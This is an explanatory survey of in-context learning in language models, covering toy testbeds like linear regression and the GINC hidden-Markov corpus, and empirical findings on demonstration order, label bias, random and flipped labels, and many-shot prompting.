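# Testbeds for in-context learning between toy tasks and full language model pretraining

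## In-context learning and the problem of studying it in small models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The loss measures how bad a prediction was, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the true next token. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model's only task is to predict the next token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pretrained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, roughly four fifths of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

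GPT-3 became famous for what it could do with examples in its prompt, the text that a user supplies for the model to continue. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give a prompt of this kind in three lines:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

A good continuation is "au revoir". The prompt contains no mention of French or translation, and the model's weights don't change after pretraining. Each completed line is a demonstration, and prompting with several is called few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. They compared this with one-shot prompts (a single demonstration) and zero-shot prompts (an instruction and no demonstration). On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and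 41.5% few-shot.

Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to learn in context, so the ability must have come from something in the text, the model or the training process. Researchers could investigate which by changing one of these and pretraining again, but this is rarely possible at GPT-3's scale. For example, Brown and colleagues could not afford to retrain the model after a bug in their filter left some test questions in the training data. Outside researchers face a further obstacle because many developers do not publish their training data. According to *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024), almost all work on understanding in-context learning has used small models and simple artificial problems because of this secrecy and the complexity of large models. These setups are testbeds, meaning combinations of training data, model and test built to study a behaviour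 of larger systems.

### Two things with one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for at least two phenomena, and a testbed can exhibit one without the other. The narrower sense is learning a task from demonstrations. The broader sense is any improvement in prediction that comes from information in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the broader sense. Later tokens in a document are easier to predict because the model has more context, so the paper measures in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many documents. A more negative score means the model gains more from context.

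Their explanation for the drop centres on induction heads. An attention head is a component of the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and most later language models, that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head works with a second head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came just before. When the current token is A, the induction head uses those records to find a position that followed an earlier A, and raises the probability of the token B found there. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it is more than a memorised table of common phrases.

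Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short window early in training, just as loss on late tokens drops relative to loss on early ones. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this gap. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, as they acknowledged.

The loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th is a poor stand-in for few-shot learning. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that, once induction heads had formed, this score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better throughout the context, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens, and after that both models improved by a similar amount. Few-shot accuracy, however, can differ sharply with model size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found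 that demonstrations lowered the accuracy of their smallest model by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different model families and training data.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, made a tighter comparison by measuring both few-shot accuracy and the loss measure on the same 12 models, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They separately disabled induction heads and "function vector" heads, whose output compactly encodes the task that the demonstrations illustrate. The two kinds overlap somewhat in behaviour, so in the decisive runs they left intact any head that ranked near the top on both. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads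 reduced it sharply. Induction heads mattered more for the loss measure, at least in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two metrics "measure two very different things" and propose calling the loss measure "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy.

Two of their other findings complicate the use of small models. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so the difference between them is smallest at the sizes testbeds tend to use. Many function vector heads also started out as induction heads during training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps models learn the more abstract mechanism. A testbed that produces only induction heads may therefore capture only an early stage in the development of in-context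 learning.

Lampinen and colleagues defend the broad definition of in-context learning. They argue that any data in which context lowers the loss will teach some form of it, and that few-shot learning is a narrow part of a spectrum that also includes following instructions and working out what a pronoun refers to. This seems right as a view of what language models do, but it is a very weak standard for testbeds because almost any structured sequence would meet it. For example, a model can get better at predicting a story as the story goes on and still be unable to learn a task from ten worked examples.

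### The regression task

The best-known toy task tests only learning from demonstrations. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues asked whether a transformer could learn to fit a linear function from examples in its prompt in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). To build each prompt, they drew a weight vector w of 20 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They then drew inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each also a list of 20 random numbers, and computed yᵢ = w·xᵢ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The prompt omits w and consists of the sequence x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, followed by a new input whose y is missing.

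The task is easy to do by hand with two dimensions instead of twenty. Only the weight vector w = (2, −1) fits the pairs (1, 1) → 1 and (3, 0) → 6, so the input (1, 4) must give −2.

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on such prompts, without any text. They trained it to predict every yᵢ given the pairs before it, using squared error as the loss. Each of the 500,000 training steps used 64 new prompts, so training covered about 32 million different weight vectors.

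The task is useful because its optimal estimator is known to be least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear function. With no noise in the data, 20 examples determine w completely, so the error of least squares falls to zero. The transformer's error was close to this. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, it reached 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The model could not have achieved this by memorizing weight vectors from training, since Garg and colleagues calculated that picking the best of the 32 million it had seen would still leave an error of about 0.2. The model also performed well when they restricted the example inputs to one region of the space and put the new input in another, but it did much worse when they made the inputs three times larger than in training (an error of 0.58 after 40 examples).

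A transformer can run something that works like a learning algorithm on the contents of a prompt. Linear regression has stayed popular as a task for studying this. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, uses it to present in-context learning, and *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (2026) calls regression "a very rewarding sandbox".

### How far this is from pretraining

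Garg and colleagues left open how far such learning exists in language models. Akyürek and colleagues write of a "significant gap" between problems like regression and what models do after training on large text corpora. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, add that the toy set-ups differ so much from one another that it is unclear which findings are general. A testbed's realism gap is the set of differences between it and real pretraining that could stop a finding from carrying over. The regression task has at least five such differences.

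The regression model takes continuous inputs, in the form of lists of real numbers, and returns a single number, whereas GPT-3 takes tokens from a fixed vocabulary and returns a probability for each possible next token. A regression target is one exact value, but a sentence can have many reasonable continuations, and an answer may run to several structured sentences. The examples in a regression prompt are also independent of one another, unlike neighbouring sentences in a document. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* studies what happens when the examples depend on one another.

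A deeper difference is what the model is trained to do. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes training on ordinary text, where in-context learning emerges as a by-product, from training on an explicit in-context learning objective, where every training sequence is a list of input-output pairs and the test sequences have the same form. Garg and colleagues used an explicit objective, so their model could rely on the format and was trained directly on the skill they tested.

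A few-shot prompt is unlike most of the text a real language model is trained on. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that lists people with their nationalities. A biography usually goes from the name to the nationality and then to the occupation. The prompt goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which hardly ever happens in biographies, yet GPT-3 still picks up the pattern. The contrast is a matter of degree, since web pages do sometimes repeat a small task several times in a row, as Brown and colleagues point out. Still, this seems the most serious of the five differences. The regression task can show that a transformer can learn from demonstrations, but it can't explain why predicting ordinary text would produce that ability, because the model isn't trained on ordinary text.

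The regression model is also trained on a single family of tasks. Garg and colleagues tried others (sparse linear functions, decision trees, small neural networks) but trained a new transformer for each. GPT-3 handled more than two dozen datasets with one set of weights, so its demonstrations served partly to identify the task, such as translation or arithmetic. In regression, the type of task is fixed before the prompt begins, so the model only has to infer w.

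The regression model also has no stored knowledge that could help or interfere with a new prompt, because each prompt uses a new w. The translation prompt, by contrast, contains only two word pairs, which are far too few to define French, so the model supplies the rest from its weights. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers that learned from the same demonstrations, on six text classification datasets. The language models behaved like the classifiers when the demonstrations were relevant to the question, but did better when the demonstrations were irrelevant, probably because the models could use knowledge from pretraining. Researchers cannot study how a model weighs stored knowledge against the prompt in a testbed where the model has no such knowledge.

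Last comes scale. GPT-3 has about 18,000 times as many parameters as the regression model, and some behaviours may appear only in large models.

### Four designs in between

The regression task has all of these differences at once, so when one of its findings fails to hold for a real model, it is hard to tell which difference is the cause. Researchers have therefore designed testbeds that remove some of the differences and accept the others.

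One approach is to generate an artificial corpus with a known hidden structure, as Xie and colleagues did with GINC. This small corpus is generated from a mixture of hidden Markov models (processes that move at random between unseen states and emit a visible symbol from each). Like full language model pretraining, GINC has discrete tokens, next-token training and a mismatch between documents and prompts, but it lacks meaning, world knowledge and scale. Some later corpora, such as that of Akyürek and colleagues, have richer structure, but their training sequences again have the same format as the test sequences.

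Another approach is to train models on simplified natural language. *TinyStories* (2023) is a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write fluently from it. The dataset keeps real words, grammar and ordinary prose, but it covers a narrow range of subjects, and researchers no longer know exactly what process generated the data.

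A third group of researchers fine-tunes a finished language model, or trains it further, on synthetic tasks. *MachineLearningLM* (2025), for instance, uses millions of artificial prediction problems in table form and trains only small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed (a method called LoRA). The model has the vocabulary, size and stored knowledge of a real language model. However, the in-context learning being tested no longer emerges from ordinary text, because the new training uses the same kind of prompt as the test.

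The fourth design starts from a checkpoint, a copy of a real model saved partway through pretraining. Training resumes with a deliberate change to the data, alongside a matched run without the change. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this design with two openly released models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Of the four designs, this one is closest to real pretraining but offers the least control, because everything before the checkpoint is already fixed. Yang and colleagues had to use a public approximation of the original corpus even for the comparison run. In one set of experiments, the altered data came to a billion tokens, which may be too little to undo or replace what the model had learned earlier.

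## How real language models behave when given examples in a prompt

To judge a testbed, we need to know what real models do with demonstrations. A behavioural signature is one measurable part of that behaviour, such as how far accuracy falls when the demonstrations have wrong labels. Accuracy that rises with more demonstrations is a weak signature on its own, since Garg and colleagues' regression transformer, which was not trained on language, also shows it. Patterns that a well-behaved learning algorithm would not show are more useful. Reordering the examples changes real models' answers, one example sometimes gives worse accuracy than none, and random labels barely reduce accuracy in some settings.

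### More demonstrations and larger models

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. For example, when translating from French to English, GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) zero-shot, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64.

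The pattern holds on average but not for every task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, a full prompt of demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy only from 78.9% to 79.3%. Few-shot performance also stayed poor on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. A testbed with a single task could therefore miss the rise for reasons unrelated to how realistic it is.

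In more recent models, classification accuracy still rises with the number of demonstrations. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found a steady increase up to 128 demonstrations in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Example order and label bias

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, into the prompt of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and tried every order. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The least-squares estimator from the regression task and gradient descent on all the examples at once would each give the same answer in any order.

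They traced much of the instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and labels that were common words in the pretraining text. The pull of the last example could outweigh the majority: after a mostly positive set of reviews that ended with a negative one, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The same habits appeared when the answer was a fact. With four factual examples in the prompt, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four, when only 24.7% should have. (Yang and colleagues later built a diagnostic around the difference between copying an answer and composing one.)

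They measured the bias by replacing the test review with the string "N/A", which has no sentiment, so an unbiased model should give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and chose the label with the larger result. Suppose a review gets 55% for positive and 45% for negative. Then 0.55/0.618 is 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 is 1.18, so the corrected answer is negative. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

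Bias towards one label does not fully explain why accuracy depends on the order of the examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested up to 24 orders of the same examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 100 million to 175 billion parameters. Most bad orders produced lopsided predictions, but accuracy still varied widely between orders after correcting for this bias. Larger models were less sensitive to order on only some datasets. On SST-2, the standard deviation across prompts was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest, but the largest still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points on Subj, where the model decides whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

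Good orders did not carry over between models either. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% in the next size down, and the rankings of orders on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. A testbed should therefore reproduce the spread in accuracy between orders, but not necessarily which orders are good.

The order of examples seems to matter much less in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 Nano and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each task, it ran ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The standard deviation between orders averaged 2.0 points, or about ten questions on its 500-question tests, compared with 2.3 points when the examples changed and the order stayed fixed. Its prompts held 8 to 28 demonstrations instead of four, and its datasets were mostly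 different, so better models may not explain all of the drop since 2021. GPT-5 Nano was no steadier than the other models, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between orders. The paper did not test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

Prompt length also changes how much the order of examples matters, but the direction depends on the task. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that shuffling the examples matters less in long prompts than in short ones. Chung and colleagues confirmed this for classification, but when the examples contained worked reasoning, results varied more between orders as they added more examples.

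### When demonstrations make things worse

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with many. These figures are not quite comparable because only the prompts with examples presented the passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise this format. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar dip on DBPedia, where one example lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. They found that GPT-3 often just repeated the label of that example.

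Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, offer a different explanation for what they call early ascent, an error that rises before it falls. Their mathematical model modifies the regression task so that the tasks come in clusters. Cluster m has probability πₘ, and its tasks have weight vectors near a centre wₘ and inputs near a centre of their own. For a new input x, the best possible prediction is

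```
prediction = x · (π̃₁w̃₁ + π̃₂w̃₂ + … )
```

where the tildes mark values updated on the demonstrations. Demonstrations do two things in this formula. They change the probability of each cluster, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval when it dominates, and they move each cluster's centre towards the function in the prompt, which is task learning. If the clusters are tight, the probabilities change first.

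A one-dimensional case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one cluster has slopes and inputs near +1, and the other has slopes and inputs near −1. The prompt uses a slope of −1 but inputs near +1. With no demonstrations, the best guess lies between the two slopes, perhaps around 0, and the squared error in the slope is 1. If the labels are noisy enough that the inputs are stronger evidence than the labels, a few demonstrations make the wrong cluster seem more likely. The guess moves to +1 and the squared error rises to 4. The guess reaches −1 only after many more demonstrations. Lin and Lee prove that early ascent must occur when the clusters are tight enough and the most misleading task gives a larger error than having no demonstrations.

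In one reported example, the prompt to GPT-3.5 contained an English question about the colour of an apple, its Korean translation, and a second English question about a banana. GPT-3.5 should have translated the second question, but instead answered it, saying in Korean that bananas are yellow.

Copying a label and retrieving the wrong task could both produce a dip in accuracy. The accuracy curve alone can't distinguish them, but they produce different errors. A model that copies will repeat the label in the prompt, whereas a model that has retrieved the wrong task will give a good answer to some other task.

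*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), which studies the use of language models to prepare the context for a question, reports that demonstrations misled models into errors. It attributes these errors to the length of the context, which impaired reasoning, and to the tendency of examples to distract models from the target problem.

### Do the labels matter?

The most disputed behavior is how models respond to the labels in demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and usually stayed above the zero-shot level.

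Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings Min and colleagues tried. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, which picks the label that is most probable after the input, but barely lowered it under channel scoring, which picks the label that makes the input text most probable. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

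Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the average hid large differences. On a hate speech dataset, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was about 80 points less accurate with all-wrong labels than with all-correct ones. To compare such effects, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and called its slope the sensitivity. Under direct scoring, sensitivity averaged about 0.3 over 17 datasets, meaning that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. Random labels in a balanced two-way task are right half the time, so this slope implies a loss of around 15 points, far more than Min and colleagues' average.

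A second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, compares the benefit of correct labels with the whole benefit of demonstrations:

```
ratio = (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − zero-shot)
```

Suppose a model scores 60% zero-shot, 80% with correctly labeled examples and 74% with randomly labeled ones. Random labels remove 6 of the 20 points gained from the examples, a ratio of 0.3, so 70% of the benefit remains.

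Yoo and colleagues also found that channel scoring, the "N/A" correction and more detailed task descriptions all reduced sensitivity to the labels. Sensitivity was lowest on datasets where the model could hardly do the task, since wrong labels can't do much harm to a model that is already guessing. This seems to me their most important finding for anyone building a small testbed.

### Task recognition and task learning

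Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that demonstrations work in two ways. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows from pretraining and applies what it knows. In task learning, it acquires a new mapping from inputs to labels. Under pure task recognition, the pairing of inputs with labels carries no information:

```
p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})
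```

Film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification to a language model, regardless of which label is paired with which review.

They separated task recognition from task learning with three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so that only task recognition could help. The third kept the correct pairings but replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all description of the task, so that the model had to learn the mapping. They redrew the mapping for every prompt because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

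Accuracy with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels was poor in small models and rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones. Pan and colleagues concede that the models might still be using an advanced form of recognition, mapping the symbols back to a concept they already have.

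Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was correlated with worse in-context learning. A testbed's scores on the two abilities may therefore not improve together.

In an experiment by Lin and Lee, GPT-4 appeared to recognise ordinary addition first and learn a new rule as it saw more examples. They gave it sums that followed a consistently altered version of addition. Measured against ordinary addition, its error rate fell from 75.0% with no examples to 33.9% with two, then rose to 85.1% with 16. Measured against the altered rule, it fell from 95.9% with two examples to 16.8% with 16. Lin and Lee also extended Min and colleagues' random-label experiment beyond 32 demonstrations, using models with longer context windows, and found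 that random labels did raise the error.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tests whether models follow examples that contradict what they already know. Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were labeled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. Accuracy below 50% on a two-way task therefore means that the model followed the swapped labels. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and GPT-3's did not fall below chance even at 175 billion parameters.

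They concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale. The GPT-3 result complicates this conclusion, because they had to class a 175-billion-parameter model as "small" based on its behavior. Google's PaLM gives clearer evidence, because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) differ only in size. When the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar", the two smaller versions scored around chance on RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the largest scored well above chance.

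Instruction tuning, which trains a finished model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest version. It also made the model rely more on the ordinary meanings of labels. When the labels were flipped, untuned PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, but none of the tuned versions scored below random guessing.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, questioned both ends of this account. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations that fitted in the context. They recorded both accuracy and log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Log likelihood can change even when accuracy does not. For example, if the probability of the correct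 label falls from 95% to 60%, accuracy stays the same but the log likelihood drops by 0.46.

By this measure, random labels nearly always hurt a model that could do the task. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, performance fell by 0.51 on SST-2 and 0.80 on news topics, but only 0.04 on MRPC, a paraphrase test. The models also learned to tell apart private messages written by two of the paper's authors, a mapping that could not have been in the training data.

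Kossen and colleagues found that models predicted flipped labels better than chance, including some models that Wei and colleagues would have called small. But even with a full context, the models' confidence levelled off below what it was for ordinary labels. The two groups disagree partly because they define "overriding" differently. Wei and colleagues counted a model as having overridden its prior once its answers mostly followed the prompt, whereas Kossen and colleagues required it to become as confident in the flipped labels as in the ordinary ones. Kossen and colleagues did not test any model as large as the biggest PaLM, so they can't rule out that it would have met their standard.

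Position also mattered when Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to flipped labels, or the reverse, halfway through a prompt. The models' predictions tended to follow the rule nearer the question, even though both rules had the same number of examples.

### Why the label results seemed to conflict

The studies differed in almost every part of their set-up:

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Demonstrations | Main measure | Finding |
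|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 774 million to 175 billion | 16 | F1 score or accuracy | Random labels cost 0 to 5 points |
| Yoo and colleagues | 1.5 to 175 billion | 1 to 16 | Accuracy | Large losses on some datasets, none on others |
| Wei and colleagues | 350 million to 540 billion, some undisclosed | Usually 16 per label | Accuracy | Some large models follow flipped labels |
| Pan and colleagues | 350 million to 175 billion | Up to 32 | Accuracy | Random labels flat, abstract labels rise with size |
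| Kossen and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | As many as fit | Log likelihood, accuracy and entropy | Random labels nearly always hurt |

Model size explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Most of Min and colleagues' evidence came from models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, and they ran GPT-3 on only six datasets. Pan and colleagues found the same small performance gap between correct and random labels in small models given few examples, but the gap grew with larger models or more examples. Size can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Yoo and colleagues saw some of their largest effects at 6 billion parameters and found that sensitivity to labels levelled off above that.

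The choice of metric explains why small effects on accuracy can hide larger effects on confidence, but it does not explain Yoo and colleagues' result, which they measured with plain accuracy. The scoring method and the choice of datasets probably contributed more to that result. Min and colleagues noted that several of their models, under direct scoring, did not clearly beat guessing on many datasets. Averaging over such cases makes labels look less important than they are.

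The experiments mostly agree when compared at the same model size, with the same number of examples, and on tasks the models can do. It is still unclear whether any amount of prompting can fully remove a preference learned in pretraining.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

Models later than GPT-3 can take thousands of demonstrations in a prompt. According to Chung and colleagues, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) and work by Bertsch and colleagues showed that this can rival fine-tuning. Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with thousands of demonstrations on many datasets with a large number of possible labels. Choosing the examples most similar to the question helped a lot in short prompts but less in long ones, and grouping examples by label lowered performance.

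Adding examples can also lower performance. *AdapShot* (2026), a paper on choosing how many examples to use, reports that Llama-3.1-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 76% to 73% when the number of examples rose from 256 to 512. On another task, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 256 examples. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, adding more material to a prompt first raised performance, then eventually lowered it below the level reached with no demonstrations. This pattern is the reverse of early ascent, and it may reflect how models handle long inputs more than how they learn from examples.

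Models differ more when the demonstrations include worked reasoning. Chung and colleagues compared four ordinary models with four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. With extra demonstrations, the ordinary models' results on mathematics were unstable, and even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, could get worse, while the reasoning models improved. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 66.2% on geometry with 16 demonstrations and 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning of its own. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 demonstrations.

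Choosing examples similar to the question also stopped helping on these tasks. On BANKING77, a dataset of customer queries with many possible labels, the most similar examples worked better than the least similar ones, but in mathematics they worked worse. Chung and colleagues suggest that this is because two problems can look alike but need different methods.

### A checklist for testbeds

Items 1, 3, 6 and 7 below come closest to being general facts about language models, because they held across the model families and sizes tested. The others depend on model size, training or generation. A small testbed should therefore be compared with a real model of similar size. For example, a 300-million-parameter testbed model that ignores flipped labels is behaving as real models of that size do.

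1. **Accuracy rises with demonstrations.** Measure accuracy at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations and average over several tasks. Individual tasks may stay flat.
2. **Larger models gain more.** Train at least three sizes on the same data and compare the difference between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy. This is a trend across sizes, and the smallest models can lose accuracy.
3. **Order changes the result.** Run ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, on the same test questions, and average the standard deviation within each set. Some spread appears in every generation tested, but its size varies with the model, the task and the length of the prompt.
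4. **Predictions lean towards certain labels.** Put a neutral input after a balanced prompt, then change which label comes last. The large biases above come from GPT-2 and GPT-3, so their strength belongs to that generation. An artificial corpus needs its own equivalent of "N/A".
5. **A few demonstrations can do worse than none.** Keep the format the same throughout, look for an early rise in error, and check whether the wrong answers copy a label or solve another task. This depends on the task and the prompt.
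6. **Random labels leave some of the benefit.** Compare correct labels, random labels and no demonstrations. Task recognition appears even in models of 350 million parameters, but the benefit can shrink as random examples accumulate.
7. **Correct labels still matter.** Compare the log likelihood of the right answer under correct and random labels, using only tasks where correct labels beat guessing. The effect is usually larger in bigger models.
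8. **Models can learn arbitrary labels.** Replace the labels with symbols and redraw the mapping for each prompt. This task learning improves strongly with size, and instruction tuning helped it in PaLM.
9. **Flipped labels win only in part.** Swap familiar labels and record both answers and confidence. The test requires labels whose meaning stayed fixed during training. Results vary with size, and instruction tuning made PaLM more resistant.
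10. **Gains continue over hundreds of demonstrations.** Use a task with many possible labels and fill the context window. The number at which accuracy peaks varies by model and task, and gains from worked reasoning appear mainly in reasoning models.

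## Pretraining on a mixture of hidden Markov models

The regression task could not show why training on ordinary documents leads to few-shot learning. Xie and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2021 and built the GINC corpus to go with it. They start from the observation that documents are coherent over long stretches. A biography, for example, keeps its pattern of names, nationalities and occupations throughout. They call the hidden variable that sets this pattern the document's concept. No sentence states the concept, so a model can predict later tokens well only if it infers the concept from earlier ones, and next-token training therefore rewards this inference.

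A prompt then triggers the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred the biography concept will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account, the demonstrations only give the model evidence about which pretraining process the prompt follows, rather than teaching it a new task. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), which builds a larger family of artificial sequences on the same idea, calls this account "a prominent theory" of why in-context learning emerges.

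Xie and colleagues also give a reason why a small testbed could be enough. Real language models are large, but they also learn from highly varied text. If the corpus has only a few concepts and hidden states, even a small model is large relative to its data.

### From hidden states to a corpus

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process that produces a sequence of symbols. At each step, the process is in one of a fixed set of states, which an observer does not see. It emits a visible symbol and then moves to its next state, with the probabilities of both depending only on the current state. The transition matrix contains the probabilities of moving from each state to the next.

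Suppose there are three states (name, nationality and occupation) and each emits a suitable word. In one HMM, a name leads to a nationality, a nationality to an occupation and an occupation to a new name, each with probability 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the other possible state. A second HMM has the same words but runs in the opposite direction. Given that the text "Curie Polish physicist" starts with a name, its two transitions have probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the first HMM and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the second, so the text is 81 times as likely under the first. States are not always this easy to identify, since "Polish" could also be the name of a language.

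In GINC, Xie and colleagues use five HMMs, one for each concept. Each hidden state combines an entity (such as Einstein) and a property (such as nationality), with ten possible values each. The entity and property change independently. The property changes quickly, but the entity stays the same from one step to the next with a probability of at least 0.9, so a passage tends to stay on one subject. A ten-by-ten table gives the token for each pair of entity and property. All five concepts share this table and the Markov chain for entities, and differ only in the transition matrix for properties, which determines, for example, whether a nationality tends to follow a name.

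The tokens are meaningless strings such as "l" and "aw", from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150. One property always produces a backslash, which serves as the delimiter, and random tokens fill the other 90 cells of the table. With a vocabulary of 50, each token fills almost two cells on average, so the hidden state behind a token can be ambiguous. With 150, there is much less ambiguity, and the task becomes easier even though there are more possible answers. Xie and colleagues generate each document by choosing a concept at random and running its HMM for 10,240 steps. The corpus has 1,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens.

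For a prompt, they choose a concept and a starting property, then generate each example separately. In their illustration the starting property is 5 and the first random entity is 3, and the table gives "l" for this pair. The process moves to property 4 and stays with entity 3, which gives "aw", and so on until the example has k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last one is the output. A backslash follows, and the next example starts again at property 5 with a new random entity:

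```
x₁ y₁ \ x₂ y₂ \ … \ xₙ yₙ \ x_test
```

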